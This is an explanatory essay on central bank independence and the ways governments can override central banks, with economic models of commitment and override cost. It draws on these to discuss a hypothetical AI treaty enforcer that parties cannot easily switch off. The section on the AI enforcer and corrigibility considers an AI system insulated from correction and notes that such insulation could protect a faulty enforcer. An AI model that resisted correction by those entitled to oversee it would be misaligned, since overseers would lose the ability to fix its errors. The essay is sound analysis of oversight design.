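# Central bank independence and legislative override as a precedent for a correctable AI enforcer

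## Why central banks are independent and how they can still be corrected

Central bank independence is the legal and practical freedom of a central bank to set monetary policy without instructions from politicians. A central bank, such as the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in the United States, the Bank of England or the Bank of Canada, issues a country's money and sets the interest rate that influences most others. Most central banks now operate independently of elected governments, but politicians can usually still question their officials, replace them, or change the law that governs the bank. Economists and legal scholars have long disagreed about how hard those steps should be. The same question arises for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that would enforce an agreement between states, because people might one day need to correct it.

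### Interest rates and elections

Bank Rate, the Bank of England's main tool, is the interest it pays on money that commercial banks hold with it. When Bank Rate goes up, those banks usually charge more for loans and pay more on savings. People with mortgages have less to spend on other things, and shops facing weaker demand find it harder to raise prices, so inflation falls. A cut has the opposite effect. The Bank of England's *Interest rates and Bank Rate* (2026) explains why its Monetary Policy Committee raised the rate by a quarter of a point to 4% on 5 November 2026. Inflation was 3.5%, against a target of 2%, and the Bank expected it to reach about 5% by mid-2027 because conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy costs. The Bank had so far seen little sign of higher energy costs feeding into other prices and wages, but it raised the rate because it expected that to happen.

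Borrowers feel an interest rate increase quickly, but few voters reward politicians for the price rise it prevents. A rate cut brings its benefits first, through more spending and hiring, and higher prices later, perhaps after an election.

Richard Nixon's presidency is a well-documented case of political pressure on a central bank. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2024) found over 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials in the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016. Nixon accounted for 160 of them and Bill Clinton for 6. In each of the last two quarters of 1971, with an election a year away, Nixon met the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, 17 times. Burns wrote in his diary that "the President will do anything to be reelected", and reportedly gave in. According to a later abstract of the study, reprinted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Political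 pressure on the Fed* (2025), half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises the price level by about 7% over the following decade, with no gain in real economic activity. The estimate assumes that the 1971 spike in meetings mainly reflected pressure, although the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates was also breaking down that year. Drechsel found similarly strong effects after adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s, so the direction of the result seems more certain than the exact figure.

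### Time inconsistency

Even a government that never faced an election would have a version of this problem. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the point in 1977, and *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) retells their example of houses on a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that flood victims will get no help. People build anyway. When the flood comes, refusing help would be cruel and unpopular, so the government pays, and people learn to ignore the next warning. If they had believed the announcement, they would not have built there, and the government would have had nothing to pay for. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the promise that is best to make beforehand is no longer best to keep once others have relied on it or, as here, bet that it would be broken.

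Inflation follows the same pattern. A central bank promises stable prices, and workers and firms agree wages on that basis. If the bank then loosened monetary policy, prices would rise more than the wage agreements allowed for, making labour cheaper in real terms and encouraging firms to hire. The bank, or a minister instructing it, therefore has a reason to break the promise. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages in advance. The San Francisco Fed's *Time-Inconsistent Monetary Policies* explains that the economy ends up with higher inflation but no less unemployment. Economists call this extra inflation "inflation bias", and Robert Barro and David Gordon later put it into a formal model. Buol and Vaughan stress that the result holds even when policymakers are public-spirited and have good tools, so electing better people would not fix it.

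Kydland and Prescott's remedy was a binding rule. But rules work badly when something happens that their drafters did not foresee, and many countries have delegated instead. According to Anna Kovner (2026), director of research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, politicians who know they cannot bind themselves hand the decision to an institution with a longer time horizon. This works only if the public believes they will leave the decision there. If a minister can quietly reverse the bank whenever that is convenient, people will bargain over wages based on the inflation they expect from the minister.

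### Goals and instruments

A government can delegate some decisions to a central bank and keep others. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes goal independence, the freedom to choose the aim of policy, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means to an aim set by others. A bank with goal independence could decide, for instance, that steady output mattered more than stable prices. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence at the time, because a contract with the government set its goals and the bank chose how to reach them. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind of independence.

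The line is less clear in practice. The Fed's statute names maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates as goals but doesn't say what to do when they conflict, and the Fed itself decided that stable prices meant 2% inflation. Van 't Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, argues that such vague mandates leave central bankers making political choices, such as who bears the burden of a recession, while describing them as technical. Van 't Klooster does not conclude that delegation is undemocratic, and holds that how much latitude unelected officials get should be decided democratically. This implies that a later majority may decide it differently.

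### The channels of correction

The main ways to correct a central bank, from mildest to strongest, are testimony, appointments, a changed mandate, a formal directive, dismissal and a new statute.

A 1977 law requires the Fed, in practice its chair, to testify before Congress twice a year. This testimony does not change any decision by itself. According to research that the Richmond Fed describes, committee members were fairly quick to use these hearings to challenge the Fed's independence in the late 1970s, when inflation and unemployment were both high.

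Appointments work slowly and don't require changing the law. The president appoints the Fed's governors, subject to Senate confirmation, to long terms that expire in different years. Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Fed, regards this as how elected politicians exert control over the medium and long term. Individual senators can also use the confirmation process. In 1996, Senator Tom Harkin held up Alan Greenspan's reconfirmation as chair for months because he thought Greenspan was too concerned with inflation and not concerned enough with growth.

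When its mandate changes, a central bank keeps its tools but must use them to pursue a different goal. Changing the mandate is unusually easy in Britain. Section 12 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Treasury, the finance ministry, to tell the Bank in writing at least once a year what price stability consists of. A chancellor could therefore raise the inflation target by letter. In Canada, the government and the central bank agree on the target and have renewed it every five years.

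An override is any act by which a political authority replaces an independent body's decision with its own, and a formal directive is the clearest example. Canada's finance minister has had the power to issue one to the Bank of Canada since 1967. If the minister and the bank still disagree about policy after consulting, the minister may, with the cabinet's approval, give the governor a written directive in specific terms and for a specified period, and the bank must comply. The government must publish the directive with its reasons and lay it before Parliament within 15 days. *Don't Take It for Granted* (Ambler, Kronick and Koeppl, 2025) adds that a directive is understood to trigger the governor's immediate resignation. No minister had ever issued one when the R Street Institute's *Central Bank Independence* compared the Canadian clause with its counterparts in Britain, India, New Zealand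 and Australia.

Dismissing a central banker leaves the decision to a successor. US law allows a Fed governor to be removed only "for cause", which is generally understood to mean serious misconduct, not disagreement over interest rates. Kohn points out that this protection is partly a norm, and that President Trump has in effect been challenging it. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Governor Lisa Cook declined to appear before an administration committee considering whether she should be fired, and called the process unfair. Canada's governor holds office during "good behaviour", and Ambler and colleagues expect that any removal on that ground would be slow and might end in court.

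A new statute can alter every other item on the list, or abolish the bank. The Fed operates "solely under the authority granted by Congress", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Independence* (2026). But no bill to change its mandate or governance has gone very far, according to Brookings' *Why is the Federal Reserve independent* (2025). One obstacle is the filibuster, a Senate practice that lets a minority block most bills. An economist interviewed by Fortune (2025) doubted that Republicans would end the filibuster just to weaken the Fed, because ending it would lead to fights over many other policies. Constitutions can make change even harder. Van 't Klooster counts at least 78 that mention the central bank's status, although in most of the countries the OECD compared, an ordinary law defines the bank's role.

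The ranking is a rough one. Several years of patient appointments may change policy more than a directive that expires in three months.

### Ministers and legislatures

An override can be executive, where a minister or president directs the bank, or legislative, where the legislature does so, usually by passing a law. Most override clauses in central bank statutes give the power to a minister, who must then answer to parliament.

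The British clause, section 19 of the Bank of England Act (*Part II Monetary Policy*, 1998), lets the Treasury direct the Bank on monetary policy after consulting the governor, if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require this. The order lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and it ends after three months even if they do. While the order is in force, the section of the Act that obliges the Bank to maintain price stability has no effect, so the government controls the goal of monetary policy as well as the instrument. A Canadian minister has to publish a directive but doesn't need Parliament's approval. Ambler and colleagues want the minister to bring a motion before Parliament first, which would give the opposition a chance to debate the directive and the markets time to react.

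Canada's government also attempted a legislative override in 1961, before the directive power existed. John Diefenbaker's government thought the Bank of Canada's policy too restrictive, and the bank's governor, James Coyne, had criticised the government in speeches. The government introduced a bill declaring Coyne's post vacant. The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, passed the bill, but the Senate, where the opposition Liberals dominated, rejected it. Coyne then resigned anyway. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, would take the job only if the government clarified who had ultimate responsibility for monetary policy, and this eventually led to the directive power. The need for a legislative vote restrained Diefenbaker mainly through the Senate, because his party controlled the House.

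American law has no equivalent of section 19. Skinner and Salib (2020), in *Executive Override of Central Banks in the United States and the United Kingdom*, found an old clause that lets the Treasury "supervise and control" the Fed where their powers overlap, but its drafters had matters such as the issue of national bank notes in mind, and apparently nobody has ever invoked it. Presidents have instead pressured the Fed in private, as Nixon did. Skinner and Salib therefore ask whether a narrow, public override power might protect a central bank better than having none. They borrow a test from Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, who wrote that an override should be "transparent, subject to legislative scrutiny, constrained by clear criteria, and in practice rare". Section 19 meets that test reasonably well. Two countries are too few to settle the question, but their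 histories show that governments may still often override a central bank when no clause provides for it.

### An enforcer that nobody can switch off

An AI enforcer is a hypothetical AI system with the power to detect and sanction breaches of an international agreement. Suppose two states agree to limit a weapon and let such a system impose trade sanctions on whichever exceeds the limit. When they sign, both want the penalty to be certain. Once the system catches one of them, that state wants the sanctions lifted, and the other may too if they hurt its own exporters. The promise to punish is then time-inconsistent, like the promise to leave flood victims without help.

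There is still a strong reason to want a way to stop the system. It might misread satellite images and punish a state that had kept its commitments. AI safety researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction, retraining or shutdown by those entitled to order it. It is hard to say who is entitled to give those orders to an enforcer.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed online whether corrigibility rules out cooperation through AI. The worry was that if humans can override any commitment their AI makes, nobody can trust the AI more than they trust those humans. Christiano replied that a "treaty AI" enforcing an agreement between two parties could not be corrigible by either of them, and that this was a big reason the idea seemed a bit scary. Christiano often imagined that some judiciary could correct the AI. Such a court could be too slow or expensive to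 enforce the agreement itself, since the AI would do that. Someone would still have to construct the court, and the same questions would come up about it. Christiano also held that the question of how people can bind themselves at all should be kept separate from how they can safely hand work to an AI. Anyone who had answered the first question could then give the work to a corrigible system.

If that is right, older attempts to make promises binding are relevant, and central banking is one of the longest-running. Christiano did not draw this comparison and hardly any published work does, so applying the central bank precedent to AI is extrapolation. The British arrangement resembles Christiano's judiciary in that Parliament does not set interest rates month by month but does decide whether an override stands. The resemblance fails in another respect, because the Treasury starts the override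 and also has the most to gain from a well-timed rate cut.

The Treasury is discouraged from overriding the Bank before every election by the override cost, or *c*, which is everything the overriding authority loses by overriding, whether votes, money, time or trust. A chancellor who used section 19 would have to plead extreme economic circumstances in public and win a vote in each House to gain three months of control. If *c* were close to zero, wage bargainers would doubt the bank's promises, and a state tempted to cheat on a treaty would doubt the enforcer's threats. If *c* were so high that nobody could ever override, people would believe the promises, but a bank or an enforcer that had gone wrong would carry on. Economists disagree about how large *c* should be. Some would make it as close to prohibitive as they can, others want an override that is difficult but usable, and a third group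 would leave the final word largely with elected government.

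## The case for making override nearly impossible

The case for making it nearly impossible for politicians to override a central bank starts from time inconsistency, which affects even well-meaning governments. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) concludes that policymakers should follow rules, but not because they are "stupid or evil".

### Why good judgement is not enough

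In the 1970s many economists proposed steering the economy with control theory, the mathematics engineers use to guide machines such as rockets. A rocket's path depends only on the corrections made so far, so choosing the best correction at every moment works well. But people also react to what they expect the government to do later, so Kydland and Prescott thought control theory was the wrong tool for economic policy.

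Kydland and Prescott use patents as an example. Once somebody has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let every firm copy it. But if a government did this every time, people would soon invent few new drugs. Hardly anyone proposes this, and economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the encouragement to inventors against higher prices for buyers. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to compare monetary policies in the same way, as standing rules.

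Thinking further ahead does not solve the problem, so people in power can have good reason to limit their own power. Kydland and Prescott imagined a country that workers control. The workers might rationally adopt a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because people who feel safe from seizure save more, and the extra capital raises wages.

For monetary policy, Kydland and Prescott suggested simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke one, and institutions that would make the rules slow and difficult to change. Congress might, for example, pass monetary rules that took effect only after two years. This delay removes most of the temptation to change the rules, because many wage agreements would expire before a new rule took effect, and their replacements would allow for it. But Kydland and Prescott wanted change to be difficult "in all but emergency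 situations", and did not explain who would decide what counted as an emergency.

### Inflation bias in numbers

Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed Kydland and Prescott's inflation example into a fuller model. A simple version has two equations, which Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, describe as the standard starting point for work on rules and discretion. The first equation gives the output gap, *x*, which is how far output is above or below its normal level:

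x = π − πᵉ + u

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages, and *u* is a shock (such as a bad harvest or a jump in productivity) with mean zero and variance σ². Inflation raises output only if it is higher than people expected.

The second equation gives society's loss, which policymakers want to make as small as possible:

L = χπ² + (x − k)²

χ measures how much society dislikes inflation compared with missing its output target. That target exceeds normal output by *k*. Barro and Gordon argue that normal output is too low because income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for the economy as a whole. If *k* were zero, the central bank would have no reason to surprise anyone with inflation.

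Workers and firms agree wages first. Then the shock arrives, and the central bank sees it and chooses inflation. Because the bank can no longer change πᵉ, it minimises the loss by setting

π = (πᵉ + k − u) / (1 + χ)

People know that the bank will do this. The average shock is zero, so the inflation they expect must satisfy πᵉ = (πᵉ + k) / (1 + χ), which gives πᵉ = k/χ, the inflation bias. Actual inflation is k/χ − u/(1 + χ), which matches expected inflation on average, so the output gap is zero on average even though the bank keeps trying to push output up to *k*. The bank does offset part of each shock.

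Suppose, for illustration, that χ, *k* and σ² all equal 1. Expected inflation is then 1, and society's expected loss is 2.50. Of this loss, 1 comes from the inflation bias, 0.50 comes from shocks, and 1 comes from output falling short of *k* on average, which monetary policy cannot fix.

A rule that fixed inflation at zero would remove the bias, but the bank could no longer respond to shocks, and the loss from them would double to 1. The total expected loss would be 2.00, which is still lower than under discretion. Larger shocks could reverse that result. In this example, Haubrich and Ritter's condition for the rule to be better on average is a shock variance below 2.

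The rule needs something to enforce it. If people expect zero inflation and there is no shock, a bank that keeps its promise leaves society with a loss of 1. By creating inflation of 0.5, it could cut that year's loss to 0.50. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, call this kind of gain the temptation, and argue that a rule is credible only if breaking it brings a punishment at least as large. They examined whether losing its reputation would punish a bank enough. In their example, nobody believes a bank for a year after it cheats. The resulting loss equals the gain from cheating, but it comes a year later, and people generally give future losses less weight than present gains. The threat is therefore slightly too weak to enforce zero inflation, although it can support a rate below the one that discretion produces. The less policymakers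 care about next year, the higher that rate has to be.

If reputation is too weak a deterrent, the law might strengthen it by raising the override cost, *c*. In the illustration, *c* must be above 0.50 to protect a zero-inflation rule in a year without a shock. But the temptation to override grows with the shock. In a severe recession, with *u* at −3, abandoning the rule would cut that year's loss from 16 to 8, so *c* would have to exceed 8. For the promise to hold even in the worst years, the override cost must therefore be close to prohibitive.

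### Rogoff's conservative central banker

A fixed rule is a crude way to remove the inflation bias, because it also stops the bank from responding to shocks. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Economists call such a banker conservative, regardless of party politics. In the model, the banker puts a weight of χ + ε on inflation, while society puts a weight of only χ on it.

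The banker reasons as before but with the higher weight, so expected inflation falls from k/χ to k/(χ + ε). The banker also responds less to each shock, changing inflation by u/(1 + χ + ε). With ε = 2, expected inflation falls to a third of its earlier level, and the banker offsets a quarter of each shock instead of half. The expected loss, measured by society's own preferences, is about 1.74.

| Arrangement | Expected inflation | Share of each shock offset | Expected loss |
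|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 1 | one half | 2.50 |
| Inflation fixed at zero | 0 | none | 2.00 |
| Conservative banker, ε = 2 | 0.33 | one quarter | 1.74 |
| Ideal rule covering every shock | 0 | one half | 1.50 |

Nobody knows how to reach the ideal in the last row. It would require a law that listed every possible shock and the right response to each, and a public able to check that the bank had followed the list.

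Why should society not appoint the most conservative banker it can find? A banker with ε = 0 responds to shocks exactly as society would like. Making the banker slightly more conservative does almost no harm to that response, and it lowers expected inflation straight away, so some conservatism is always worth having. A banker with an infinite ε cares about nothing but inflation and holds it at zero whatever happens, which is the fixed rule again, with a loss of 2.00. Making this banker slightly less strict brings back a little inflation, which costs very little because the cost depends on its square, and makes output steadier. The best banker is somewhere between the two, where

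εσ² / (1 + χ + ε)³ = χk² / (χ + ε)³

The left side is the harm done by a slightly worse response to shocks, and the right side is the gain from slightly lower expected inflation. With the round numbers, the two are equal when ε is about 2.24, which gives a loss of 1.735. Setting ε too low or too high raises the loss fairly little, to about 1.81 with ε at 1 and 1.86 with ε at 10. Rogoff showed more generally that the ideal weight on inflation is "large, but finite".

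All this assumes that the government cannot remove or overrule the banker once people have agreed wages. Suppose there is no shock, and the banker with ε = 2 delivers inflation of a third, as everyone expected. The government, which has society's preferences, would now prefer inflation of two thirds, because that would cut the year's loss from 1.11 to 0.89. If dismissing the banker carried no penalty, the government would do it. People would see this coming and expect the inflation that the government would choose, so the banker's views would make no difference and the expected loss would go back to 2.50.

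Rogoff's 1985 model assumed that a legislature can hand over control of the money supply for a while. Rogoff openly acknowledged this assumption in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a conference talk from December 1986. The talk added that Congress may complain that the banker's interest rates are too high and yet reappoint the banker, because people will then expect lower inflation next time. Congress might even keep the power to revoke the bank's charter, provided that doing so takes long enough. The argument requires a promise that outlasts the current wage agreements, so a slow override may be nearly as good as none.

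Some doubted that governments could make even that promise. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, recalls that referees of the 1985 paper called an independent central bank a superficial veil that a government could strip away whenever it liked. Rogoff answered in 1986 that committee hearings and debates slow a legislature down, but conceded that if every member wanted to reverse the bank, nobody would use the right to stall.

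*Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) raises a related objection to performance contracts, under which a government rewards or penalises its central bank according to results. If nobody can make a binding promise, the temptation to inflate remains, and the contracts "merely relocate it" to the government, which could decline to enforce them. The article also disputes the need for a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. A central bank that understands the trap can keep average inflation low and still respond to shocks, because the two decisions are separate. Society would then reach the ideal row of the table without any entrenched law. Nothing physically prevents a bank from behaving this way, but in the model it would give up a gain every year by doing so, and people agreeing wages would have to believe that it always will.

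### Stronger temptation, less discretion

If a central bank's freedom is useful but open to abuse, a legislature has to decide how much to allow. Susan Athey, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe studied a central bank with private information about the economy, and *The Veil of Discretion* (Clement, 2004) explains their results. Because of this private information, society can't tell the bank what to do in each situation and check that it obeyed, and a bank that raises inflation can always say that it had a good reason.

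The three economists proved that the best contract society could write with such a bank is a fixed cap on inflation. The bank can use its judgement below the cap but may never exceed it. This works better than giving the bank less freedom after each bout of high inflation. Part of the reason, according to Kehoe, is that the bank and the public are not competing over resources, so the public gains nothing directly from restricting the bank further and further.

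They also found that the cap should be lower where the temptation to create surprise inflation is stronger. Kehoe compared an imaginary Argentina, whose tax system is so inefficient that the government wants to pay its debts through inflation, with a Chile that has a better tax system. Chile's central bank can have some discretion because it would seldom misuse it, but in Argentina even a little more discretion would raise inflation. The practical problem is that a government with a strong reason to inflate also has a strong reason to remove the cap.

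Rogoff's model supports the same conclusion. If *k* doubles to 2 in the illustration, the best ε rises from 2.24 to about 6. Larger shocks lower the best ε, which drops to about 0.9 when the variance is 4 instead of 1. *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger and Schaling, 1995) derives both relationships in a related model, where the best degree of independence rises with the benefits of unexpected inflation and falls as productivity shocks become more variable. These effects conflict for a country that is both strongly tempted to inflate and frequently hit by shocks.

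Rogoff and Bennett McCallum, two economists who discussed the Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe paper at a Federal Reserve conference, doubted that central banks know much about the economy that others don't. Kehoe replied that he doubted it too, and that this was the point of the paper. Only secret knowledge justified any discretion in the model, so anyone who thinks central banks have little of it should want a tight rule. McCallum also asked why an outside body should be able to bind a central bank that cannot bind itself. Kehoe answered that societies often create constraints by attaching bad consequences to breaking them, as the US Constitution does.

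More recent work suggests that the gains from commitment could be large. *Monetary Policy without Commitment* (Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, 2025) studies a central bank that cannot make binding promises. It uses a New Keynesian model, the standard kind for analysing monetary policy, in which only some firms can change their prices at any one time. In the model, a permanent change, such as a rise in payroll taxes, makes firms hire too few workers. A bank that could commit itself would keep inflation stable. Without commitment, the bank cuts interest rates to encourage hiring, firms anticipate this and raise their prices, and inflation jumps, then settles above its original level. Society is much worse off than it would be under a binding inflation target. However, the model includes only one-off, permanent and unexpected shocks. It leaves out the recurring shocks that make a rigid rule harmful,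 so it is better evidence of the benefits of commitment than of how rigid the commitment should be.

### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, is the closest real example of an almost impossible override. Its independence rests on the treaties of the European Union (EU). Article 7 of the bank's statute, a protocol to those treaties (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database), forbids the ECB and the national central banks to "seek or take instructions" from EU institutions, governments or anyone else. The governments promise to respect this.

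The treaty has no equivalent of the British Treasury's power to direct the Bank of England in extreme circumstances. Adding one would require all 27 EU members to agree to amend the treaty and then ratify the change under their own constitutions, which in some countries can mean a referendum. A British government with a majority in both Houses could amend the Bank of England Act in months.

The ECB's own account of its independence lists several further protections. Members of its Executive Board serve for eight years and cannot be reappointed, so they cannot win a second term by pleasing the politicians who chose them. Governors of the national central banks, who sit with them on the Governing Council, serve for at least five years. Both groups have security of tenure. The bank has its own budget, separate from the EU's, and its capital comes from the euro area's central banks.

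Requiring unanimity also deals fairly well with Rogoff's worry about a legislature in which nobody wants to stall. Euro countries have different debts and business cycles, so when one government wants lower interest rates, another is likely to want higher ones. Only an unusual crisis would make all of them want the same override at once, and in such a crisis an override might well be justified.

An AI enforcer protected in the same way would be hard to coerce. A state it had caught cheating could not switch it off without the consent of every other member. But the unanimity requirement would protect a faulty enforcer just as well, because one state that benefited from its mistakes could block a repair.

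Governments still have some influence over the ECB because they choose the members of its Executive Board. Over eight years, their choices can change the bank's views without any change to the treaty. The treaty entrenches the bank's independence much more firmly than any particular interest rate policy.

Rogoff (2021) doubts that countries needed to go so far. Many joined the euro believing it would bring them German levels of inflation. He thinks Spain, Italy, Portugal and Greece could probably have achieved much lower inflation by making their own central banks independent, without the "straightjacket of the euro". His objection is partly to sharing a currency, which prevents a country from setting interest rates to suit its own economy even if the treaty is easy to amend. It also rests on a guess about how firmly those governments would have committed to leaving their own central banks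 alone.

### Emergencies and unforeseen events

The main objection to making override nearly impossible is that rigid commitments do the most harm in extreme conditions. In the illustration, the fixed rule produces a lower loss than discretion in ordinary years, but a higher one whenever the shock is larger than about 1.41 in either direction. If shocks are normally distributed, this happens in roughly one year in six. When the shock *u* is −3, the loss is 16 under the rule and 12.5 under discretion, even though the loss under discretion includes the inflation bias.

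Haubrich and Ritter point out that a government that keeps its discretion this year can still adopt a rule next year, but it cannot undo a truly irrevocable rule. Earlier models compared the average results of rules and discretion, as if a government could choose only once. In Haubrich and Ritter's numerical example, a government that had to choose permanently between a rule and discretion would always choose the rule. A government that is free to wait should put off the commitment whenever the current shock is large, which is about 30% of the time. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. This may help explain why politicians who accept the argument for rules are slow to adopt them, although politicians who simply enjoy having power would behave the same way.

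These calculations concern shocks whose size and likelihood are known. Events that a rule's drafters never imagined are a harder problem. Milton Friedman wanted the US Constitution to require the money supply to grow at a fixed rate. Rogoff (2021) argues that this would have been a mistake, because Friedman did not foresee how new ways of paying would make the demand for money unstable. The rule would have become harmful, and repealing it would have required another constitutional amendment.

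The obvious remedy, an exception for emergencies, is hard to write. Rogoff pointed out in the 1986 talk that a precise clause will miss the next surprise, but making it vague invites abuse. Even a wartime exception would lead to arguments about what counts as a war and what should happen to the money supply afterwards. Policymakers may also fail to use an exception in time. Rogoff believes that central banks made the recession after the 2008 financial crisis deeper and longer by failing to depart quickly from their usual targets. Most of them were legally free to do so, which suggests that habit can make a policy as rigid as a treaty can.

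According to Clement, Kehoe had two answers to this objection. The first was that events nobody could have dreamed of are too rare to matter when designing a rule. The second was that people have seen stock market crashes and terrorist attacks before and can prepare for them. In such cases Kehoe would let the Fed exceed its inflation cap, but with conditions. If inflation passed 4%, for example, the Fed's chair might have to explain the reasons to Congress, or its rate-setting committee might have to approve the decision unanimously.

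This is a considerable concession from a critic of discretion. Kehoe would leave the decision to break the rule with the central bank. The economist Susanne Lohmann had proposed in 1992 letting the government overrule the bank, but with consequences for the government serious enough that it would do so only after an extreme shock.

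## The case for an override that is available but costly

In 1992, Lohmann proposed letting the government overrule its central bank at a cost. Lohmann's *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003) later criticized other economists for taking one of two extreme positions. Rogoff had in effect assumed that overriding a central bank is infinitely costly, and Adam Posen that it costs nothing. Neither assumption fits what governments do. They dismiss central bankers and abandon monetary targets, but they also make large sacrifices to keep commitments they could legally drop, as many did under the gold standard.

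### Rules with room for surprises

Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, had already argued for combining a rule with some discretion. Central banks learn from experience how to respond to recurring shocks, and they could write those responses down as a rule. Rare shocks are harder to write rules for. Nobody could confidently predict how the oil price rises of the 1970s would affect output and inflation. When share prices crashed in October 1987, economists broadly agreed on how central banks should respond at first, but not on how much of the extra money to leave in the banking system once prices had settled.

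If a central bank kept revising its rule as it learned more, the public would have trouble telling an honest revision from an excuse for more inflation. Flood and Isard therefore preferred a simple rule that anyone can check, with discretion for unusual events, and argued that this mixture can do better than either a rigid rule or full discretion. The mixture also weakens the usual objections to particular rules, such as Friedman's fixed rate of money growth, because the central bank could set the rule aside when it stopped working.

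But a policymaker who decides what counts as unusual can find a reason to make an exception in any election year. Lohmann's answer was to penalize the government for each exception it makes.

### Lohmann's model step by step

Lohmann's model adds one decision to Rogoff's. Events happen in this order:

1. The government appoints a conservative central banker, who puts a weight of χ + ε on inflation where society puts χ. It also fixes *c*, the cost it will bear if it overrides the banker.
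2. Workers and firms form an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and agree wages.
3. The shock *u* arrives, and both the banker and the government see it.
4. The banker chooses a rate of inflation.
5. The government either accepts the banker's choice or pays *c* and sets inflation itself.

The easiest way to solve the model is to start from the last step. By then wages are fixed, and a government that shares society's preferences would choose inflation of (πᵉ + k − u)/(1 + χ). A banker left alone would choose (πᵉ + k − u)/(1 + χ + ε), which is closer to zero. Leaving the banker alone therefore costs the government

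ε²(πᵉ + k − u)² / ((1 + χ)(1 + χ + ε)²)

compared with its own preferred policy. The government will override only if this is more than *c*, which happens when

|πᵉ + k − u| > ((1 + χ + ε)/ε)·√(c(1 + χ))

The banker can work this out too. After an ordinary shock the condition does not hold, and the banker does what he or she thinks best. After an extreme shock, insisting on low inflation would bring an override, and the banker would end up with the government's preferred rate. The banker does better by raising inflation just enough to make the government indifferent between accepting it and paying *c*. After a severe recession, that rate is

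(πᵉ + k − u)/(1 + χ) − √(c/(1 + χ))

Economists call this accommodation. Because the banker always gives way in time, the government never overrides and never incurs *c*, but the threat still changes policy. In *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, Geraats (2005) analysed a similar game in which the government tolerates any inflation rate within a fixed distance of the rate it prefers. A central bank that wants a rate outside that range moves to the edge of it. Average inflation is therefore higher than it would be without the threat, even though no override takes place.

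The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how much an override power matters. Canada's directive power, for instance, may have gone unused because using it would be too politically damaging, because the Bank of Canada stayed within what ministers would tolerate, or because the Bank and ministers seldom disagreed seriously.

### How often the threat matters

The numbers used for Rogoff's model can illustrate this one. Let χ, *k* and σ² equal 1, let ε equal 2, and suppose that shocks follow a normal distribution. Suppose also that expected inflation stays at one third, its level when nobody can override the banker. With *c* at 0.5, the threat changes policy when *u* falls below about −0.67, which happens in roughly one period in four. With *c* at 2, *u* must fall below about −2.67, which happens in roughly four periods in a thousand. The threat would also change policy after very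 large favourable shocks, but these almost never happen.

In a bad year, when *u* is −3, a banker who faces no threat of override sets inflation at 1.08, and society's loss is 11.7. With the threat present and *c* at 0.5, the banker raises inflation to 1.67 and the loss falls to 9.9.

Unlike this simplified calculation, the table accounts for inflation expectations. People negotiating wages will foresee that the banker gives way in recessions, so they will expect more inflation, which makes every year slightly worse.

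| Override cost, *c* | Expected inflation | How often the threat changes policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | always | 2.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 53% | 1.767 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 27% | 1.726 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 7% | 1.729 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.4% | 1.736 |
| Prohibitive | 0.33 | never | 1.736 |

The expected loss is lowest, at 1.724, when *c* is about 0.65. The exact figure depends on the round numbers, but Lohmann's general result is that the best *c* is positive and finite. If the government lowers *c* from a prohibitive level until the threat of an override matters only after the very worst shocks, it limits the banker's conservatism in the years when that does the most harm. Those years are so rare that expected inflation hardly changes. Raising *c* a little from zero works like making the banker slightly more conservative. Expected inflation falls immediately, and the response to shocks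 hardly changes.

Allowing a costly override, rather than making its cost prohibitive, reduces the expected loss by less than 1%, which is not a strong argument for it. The gain is larger if the government also appoints a stricter banker, because the override limits the damage a strict banker can do in a crisis. With ε at 4, the expected loss is 1.762 if nobody can override the banker and 1.716 if *c* is 1. The normal distribution may also understate the gain, because it makes disasters very rare.

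Setting *c* too low does much more harm than setting it too high. Raising it from 0.65 to a level that rules out any override adds about 0.01 to the expected loss, while lowering it to zero adds nearly 0.8. Someone unsure of the right number should therefore guess high, at least if the model includes every kind of shock that matters. Lohmann's later work gives a reason to doubt that any model does. Lohmann points out that economists did not foresee German unification or the Asian financial crisis, and recommends designing institutions on the assumption that today's economic models may be wrong. An override is partly insurance against such errors, and the table cannot measure that benefit.

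### Appointing a banker and then leaning on the bank

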